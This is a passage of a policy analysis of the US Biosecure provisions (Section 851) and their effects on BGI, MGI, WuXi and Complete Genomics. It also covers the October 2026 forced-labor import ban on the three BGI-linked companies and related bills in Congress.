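A drug company that uses BGI only for commercial work can continue to do so and still hold federal contracts, provided that BGI's work is not part of performing them. This is harder to judge when the government buys the drug itself, as the VA does under FAR contracts. BGI's work is probably part of performing the VA contract if it tests every batch, but probably not if it sequenced tumor samples ten years earlier, during the search for a drug. The law doesn't define where performance begins. Akin warns that a single affected drug could stop the VA from contracting for a manufacturer's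 whole range.

Medicaid and Medicare Part B cover outpatient drugs only from manufacturers that have a VA contract, so losing that contract could have cost a manufacturer far more than its VA sales. Congress therefore allowed Medicaid and Part B to keep paying for a manufacturer's outpatient drugs if the VA finds that the manufacturer offered to sign a contract and that only Section 851 prevented it. The VA still cannot buy those drugs.

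## How the law was received and what has happened to BGI and MGI

Representative John Moolenaar, who drafted the House amendment and chairs the House committee on China, said in June 2026 that thanks to Section 851, "Americans' medical data will be protected from BGI and Wuxi Apptec" (Select Committee on the CCP, *DHS Bans Imports From Three Chinese Genomic Companies*, press release, 2026). He overstated the protection. The law will stop federal money from paying for BGI to handle more American samples, but the prohibitions have not started and will not reach private purchases, and BGI may keep whatever data it already has.

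The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), a group of legislators and outside experts that advises Congress, has praised the fiscal 2026 defense act in more general terms. Its vice chair, Michelle Rozo, credited the act with laying the foundation for "smart, strategic biotechnology policy at the Pentagon" in NSCEB's *Biotech Further Cemented as Top Tech Priority for Defense* (2026). Her praise is for the act as a whole more than for Section 851. Campbell and van der Kley count 17 biotechnology provisions in the act, many of them about building up domestic research and manufacturing.

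The main trade group, the Biotechnology Innovation Organization (BIO), backed the original measure early on, according to Fierce Pharma's *Biosecure Act heads to Trump's desk with defense spending bill*. But in a May 2024 BIO survey, 79% of its members had at least one contract with a Chinese research or manufacturing partner. These contracts are mostly for drug development, so the industry had more to lose from restrictions on the WuXi companies than on BGI.

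### The main criticisms

Critics of the 2024 bill included Representative Jim McGovern, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican. Fierce Pharma reports objections that the bill lacked due process and that naming individual companies was a "whack-a-mole" approach, since Congress would presumably have to legislate again whenever a new company caused concern. Dropping the names answered the objection to naming companies, but it answered the due process objection only for companies outside the 1260H list.

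Officials can also use their new discretion in negotiations. The Defense Department, for example, could drop BGI from the 1260H list as part of a deal with Beijing. Campbell and van der Kley worry more broadly that an administration could use the law as a weapon in economic disputes, though they saw no sign that the Trump administration intended to. So far the administration has been harder on BGI than Section 851 requires, blocking the company's imports in October 2026, shortly before a planned meeting between President Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping.

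Critics also disagree about the law's slow start. A later version of the 2024 bill gave companies until 2032 to break with the named suppliers, which Fierce Pharma describes as a response to fears of a sudden split from Chinese drug contractors. The five-year protection in Section 851 serves the same purpose. It makes sense for drugs, because a company that changes contractors has to transfer the production process, retest the product and satisfy regulators. A laboratory that replaces an MGI sequencer also has to revalidate its tests, but that is usually a smaller job. Congress gave BGI's customers a grace period designed around the needs of WuXi's customers, and anyone who supports the law mainly to protect genetic data could reasonably call it too long.

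BGI's complaint that the law protects American competitors has some support in the text. The same prohibition covers an MGI machine that sequences wheat on an offline computer and one that sequences hospital patients, which protecting data can't explain. Avoiding dependence on China for advanced equipment would explain it, but that aim is hard to tell apart from protecting Illumina. However, MGI has few American customers for Illumina to win, so Illumina would benefit mainly from a cheaper rival finding it harder to grow in the United States.

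A Justice Department rule does more than Section 851 to protect genetic data in privately funded work. Since April 2025, it has barred most transactions that would give Chinese companies access to the genomes of more than 100 Americans. The rule exempts work under federal grants and contracts, but Section 851 will cover much of that work.

The last criticism is that federal money gives Washington little power over BGI. The United States accounts for about 45% of world drug sales, so Campbell and van der Kley think the law can put heavy pressure on companies that supply drug makers. They add that President Trump's plan to tie American drug prices to the lowest in other rich countries would weaken this pressure by making the market less valuable. Neither point matters much to BGI and MGI directly, because they sell so little in the US.

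BGI and MGI could still lose private customers who want to be safe. A drug company with federal contracts might avoid any contract manufacturer that owns an MGI sequencer, even one in Europe, to save itself the trouble of checking which machine did which job. Campbell and van der Kley expect some companies to do this even where the law doesn't require it. But the early evidence from drug contracting points the other way. The WuXi companies' share of revenue from American customers held steady through the long debate over the bill, and WuXi AppTec's order backlog in the third quarter of 2025 was 41.2% higher than a year before, though some of those customers may have been signing contracts before the law arrived. Chinese makers of bioreactors, the vessels used to grow cells, did tell Campbell and van der Kley that American buyers had become nervous, but this evidence is anecdotal.

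### The import ban

On 28 October 2026, the Department of Homeland Security added BGI Group, BGI Genomics and MGI to the Entity List under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act (UFLPA) of 2021. Since the next day, US customs has presumed that the three companies' goods involve forced labor and may not enter the country. The law firm Thompson Hine notes that the presumption covers goods the companies produce "in whole or part", so it can also apply to another manufacturer's machine that contains an MGI component.

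DHS based the listing on two of the act's criteria, according to Newsroom America's *DHS Bars Three Chinese Genomics Companies from U.S. Market Over Forced Labor* (2026), which relays the department's announcement. DHS found that all three companies work with the government of Xinjiang to recruit or move forced laborers or members of persecuted groups out of the region. It found that BGI Group and BGI Genomics also source material from Xinjiang or from government labor schemes.

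The evidence that DHS described is mostly about surveillance rather than forced labor. DHS cited "credible information, including corporate and government reporting" that the companies support genetic testing in Xinjiang alongside the regional government. It argued that the authorities use the results to monitor and repress ethnic minorities, and that forced labor is part of this repression. The surveillance charge is serious, and it matches the Commerce Department's reasons for restricting exports to BGI subsidiaries in 2020 and 2023. But it is an indirect reason to ban a sequencer made in Shenzhen, and the announcement does not identify a factory, a group of workers or a shipment.

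The second criterion may not concern factories either. In *3 Chinese genomics companies strongly oppose US blacklisting* (Ma, 2026), He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, complained that Washington had even brought plant and animal genetic material into its accusations. This suggests that the "material" from Xinjiang may include biological samples.

DHS also described the companies' relationship more exactly than Tang's report did. BGI Group is the controlling shareholder of BGI Genomics. MGI is a sister company of BGI Group, not a subsidiary. The two have the same ultimate controlling shareholder, and DHS applied only the first of the two criteria to MGI.

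#### How the companies and Beijing replied

BGI Group said it "has not engaged in any form of forced labor" and that it respects international principles on human rights and labor. BGI Genomics issued a similar statement. MGI called the allegations unfounded and, unlike the other two, announced that it would challenge the designation and seek removal from the list, as Ma reports.

MGI could challenge the link between genetic testing and the movement of workers. The decision belongs to a task force chaired by DHS that includes the US Trade Representative and the departments of Labor, State, Treasury, Justice and Commerce, according to the law firm Troutman (2026). Even if MGI persuaded the task force, it would stay on the 1260H list, so Section 851 would still apply to it.

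China's Ministry of Commerce said that forced labor does not exist in China and called the listing protectionism under a human rights pretext. The ministry also said that it had already taken countermeasures over earlier additions to the list, and it promised "necessary measures" this time (Ma, *China opposes US blacklisting of three Chinese firms*, Global Times, 2026). Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun made the same promise (Ma, 2026). Neither ministry said what the measures would be.

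The China Daily opinion column *Washington weaponizing blacklist by targeting biotech* (2026) argues that the act reverses the usual burden of proof, so that a company can lose the American market without any finding of misconduct against it. The act does reverse the burden of proof, and Congress did this on purpose because outside auditors cannot investigate freely in Xinjiang. The claim about findings fits BGI less well, because DHS did make findings about the company, though it published little of the evidence behind them.

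#### What the ban reaches

The import ban applies at the border, regardless of the buyer or the source of the money. Because it needs no change to the FAR, DHS could stop MGI's goods one day after its announcement, while the prohibitions in Section 851 may not start until August 2028. Even a private clinic that Section 851 doesn't cover probably can't import an MGI sequencer.

An importer can free a detained shipment by showing that the act does not apply or by overcoming the presumption with "clear and convincing evidence". Troutman says approvals under this demanding standard are rare. The first option is of little use for an MGI machine, since the listing covers whatever MGI makes. The importer would have to show that no forced labor went into the machine or its parts, which would be very hard without MGI's full cooperation.

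The ban does not affect sequencers already in the United States, but their owners may still have trouble getting the reagents they regularly need, because customs could block MGI reagents as it could any other import. For many laboratories this will be a more pressing problem than Section 851. For example, a contractor that signs a long MGI supply agreement to use the five-year protection gains nothing if customs stops the deliveries.

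The import ban hurts MGI, which sells machines, more than it hurts BGI's sequencing services. If an American laboratory sends plant samples to BGI in China and receives the results as a computer file, customs has nothing to stop.

### Effects on business

No prohibition under Section 851 has taken effect, so BGI and MGI can have lost sales because of the law only if customers left early. Such losses would be hard to see in either company's accounts because the US is a small part of their business. MGI told the Global Times in October that its American activities were "a limited part" of its business and that its other markets were operating as usual. MGI had a reason to reassure investors, but its description agrees with Campbell and van der Kley's estimate.

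Any fall in American sales would also have several possible causes. Under Section 805, the Defense Department stopped signing contracts with listed companies in June 2026. The Justice Department's data rule discourages laboratories from sending human samples to BGI. Tang notes that the 1260H listing by itself harms a company's reputation. From 29 October 2026, the import ban is the most likely explanation for any sudden drop in MGI's US shipments. The ban has a separate legal basis from Section 851.

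#### Complete Genomics

The legislation has more clearly influenced company ownership. In early 2025, months before Section 851 passed, WuXi AppTec sold the US and British operations of its Advanced Therapies subsidiary to the New York firm Altaris, and its American medical device testing business to NAMSA. Campbell and van der Kley attribute these sales, and Complete Genomics' plan to manufacture in San Jose, to the threat of the bill.

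Reports have linked Complete Genomics to a deal with Swiss Rockets, a Swiss biotechnology group. A full sale would end the corporate tie to MGI on which much of the case against Complete Genomics rests, but it would not settle the matter, because the company is now on the 1260H list in its own right. Ropes & Gray's *Department of Defense Releases Updated 1260H List That Includes WuXi AppTec* (2026) names it among the companies on the June 2026 list.

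As long as Complete Genomics stays on that list, OMB can designate it in the same way as BGI and MGI, and the Defense Department's contract ban also applies to it. A new Swiss owner would have a good argument for removal, especially after WuXi AppTec's success in court, but it would have to persuade the Defense Department or a judge.

The import ban could also affect Complete Genomics. DHS did not name the company, and sequencers built in San Jose are not imports, but parts and reagents from MGI are. If the San Jose plant mainly assembles components from Shenzhen, the ban could stop production regardless of who owns the company. If the plant can make the components or buy them elsewhere, Complete Genomics could become a real American supplier of technology that MGI developed, though it is unclear whether the Defense Department would accept that.

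#### Illumina in China

China put Illumina on its unreliable entity list in February 2025, on the day new US tariffs on Chinese goods took effect, and a month later banned it from exporting sequencers to China. China has since lifted the export ban, but Campbell and van der Kley report that Illumina was still on the list as of early 2026 and that Chinese customers needed government approval to buy from it. They expect Chinese research institutes to avoid the company, and quote an interviewee who said it was "no longer worth the operational uncertainty" even if its machines performed well. Illumina's revenue in China fell 30% year on year in the fourth quarter of 2025.

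Beijing listed Illumina ten months before Section 851 became law, so it cannot have been retaliating for the enactment. Illumina's lobbying for the 2024 bill may have made it a target, since it is the only life sciences company on the list, but the timing makes the tariffs at least as likely a reason. In either case, MGI is the obvious alternative for Illumina's Chinese customers, and it may well have gained more business from Beijing's measures than it has lost so far to Section 851.

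### Bills that could follow

The defense act for fiscal year 2027 is the most likely place for Congress to change Section 851. The House passed its version in July 2026 by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared that version with the Senate Armed Services Committee's text. Congress was still working on the act in early December.

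NSCEB has published lists of the main biotechnology provisions in the two committees' bills, and none of the items would amend Section 851 or single out BGI. The lists are selective, and the final compromise may contain something new. Two of the items could still matter to companies that work with BGI or MGI:

- Section 882 of the Senate committee's bill would have the Secretary of Defense stop certain organizations that work with the department from giving sensitive synthetic biology information to "foreign entities of concern", according to NSCEB's *Senate Committee Again Advances Biotech Priorities for Defense* (2026). Section 851 restricts what contractors buy, while this would restrict what they share.
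- The House committee's bill would require annual reports on critical supply chain dependencies in the biotechnology that the Defense Department buys or funds. Such reports could reveal how many of its contractors rely on MGI machines.

Congress has paid more attention this year to American investment in China and drug licensing deals with Chinese companies. In June, House members proposed an amendment to add the Biotech Investment National Security Act to the defense bill, one of more than 1,100 amendments submitted, according to BioCentury's *House committee to vote on China investment and in-licensing restrictions* (2026). Senators Pete Ricketts and Elissa Slotkin introduced a Senate bill with the same name on 6 August, as Bergeson (2026) notes in *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Prevent “Offshoring Biotech Industry to Communist China”*. Wu (2026) found in *At BIO, tension over China biotech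 deal regulation looms* that biotech investors and executives worry that blanket bans on deals with Chinese companies would hold back American entrepreneurs.

The administration has moved in the same direction without waiting for that bill. In October it included biotechnology in proposed rules on American investment abroad. Moolenaar welcomed this in the Select Committee on the CCP's *New Biotech Investment Rules Help Stop CCP Takeover of Medicine Supply Chains* (2026). The rules could make it harder for BGI and MGI to raise money from Americans, but would not affect what a laboratory may buy from them.

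Representative Sheri Biggs introduced a milder bill, the Biotech Defense Act, on 22 October. It would require the Secretary of Defense to write a strategy on the threat from foreign adversaries' biotechnology, including their ability to disrupt military supply chains, according to Bergeson (2026), in *House Bills Targeting Chinese Technology in U.S. Defense Systems Would Address Biotechnology*. The bill would not add restrictions on purchases.

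Some proposals would expand the federal work that Section 851 closes to MGI. NSCEB's *Biotech Amendments in the FY27 NDAA Process* lists one from Representative Stephanie Bice that would have the Interior Department sequence the animals, plants, fungi and microbes on US public lands. If Congress adopted it and the work continued past 2028, the department could not buy MGI sequencers for it, even though the work would involve no human genomes.
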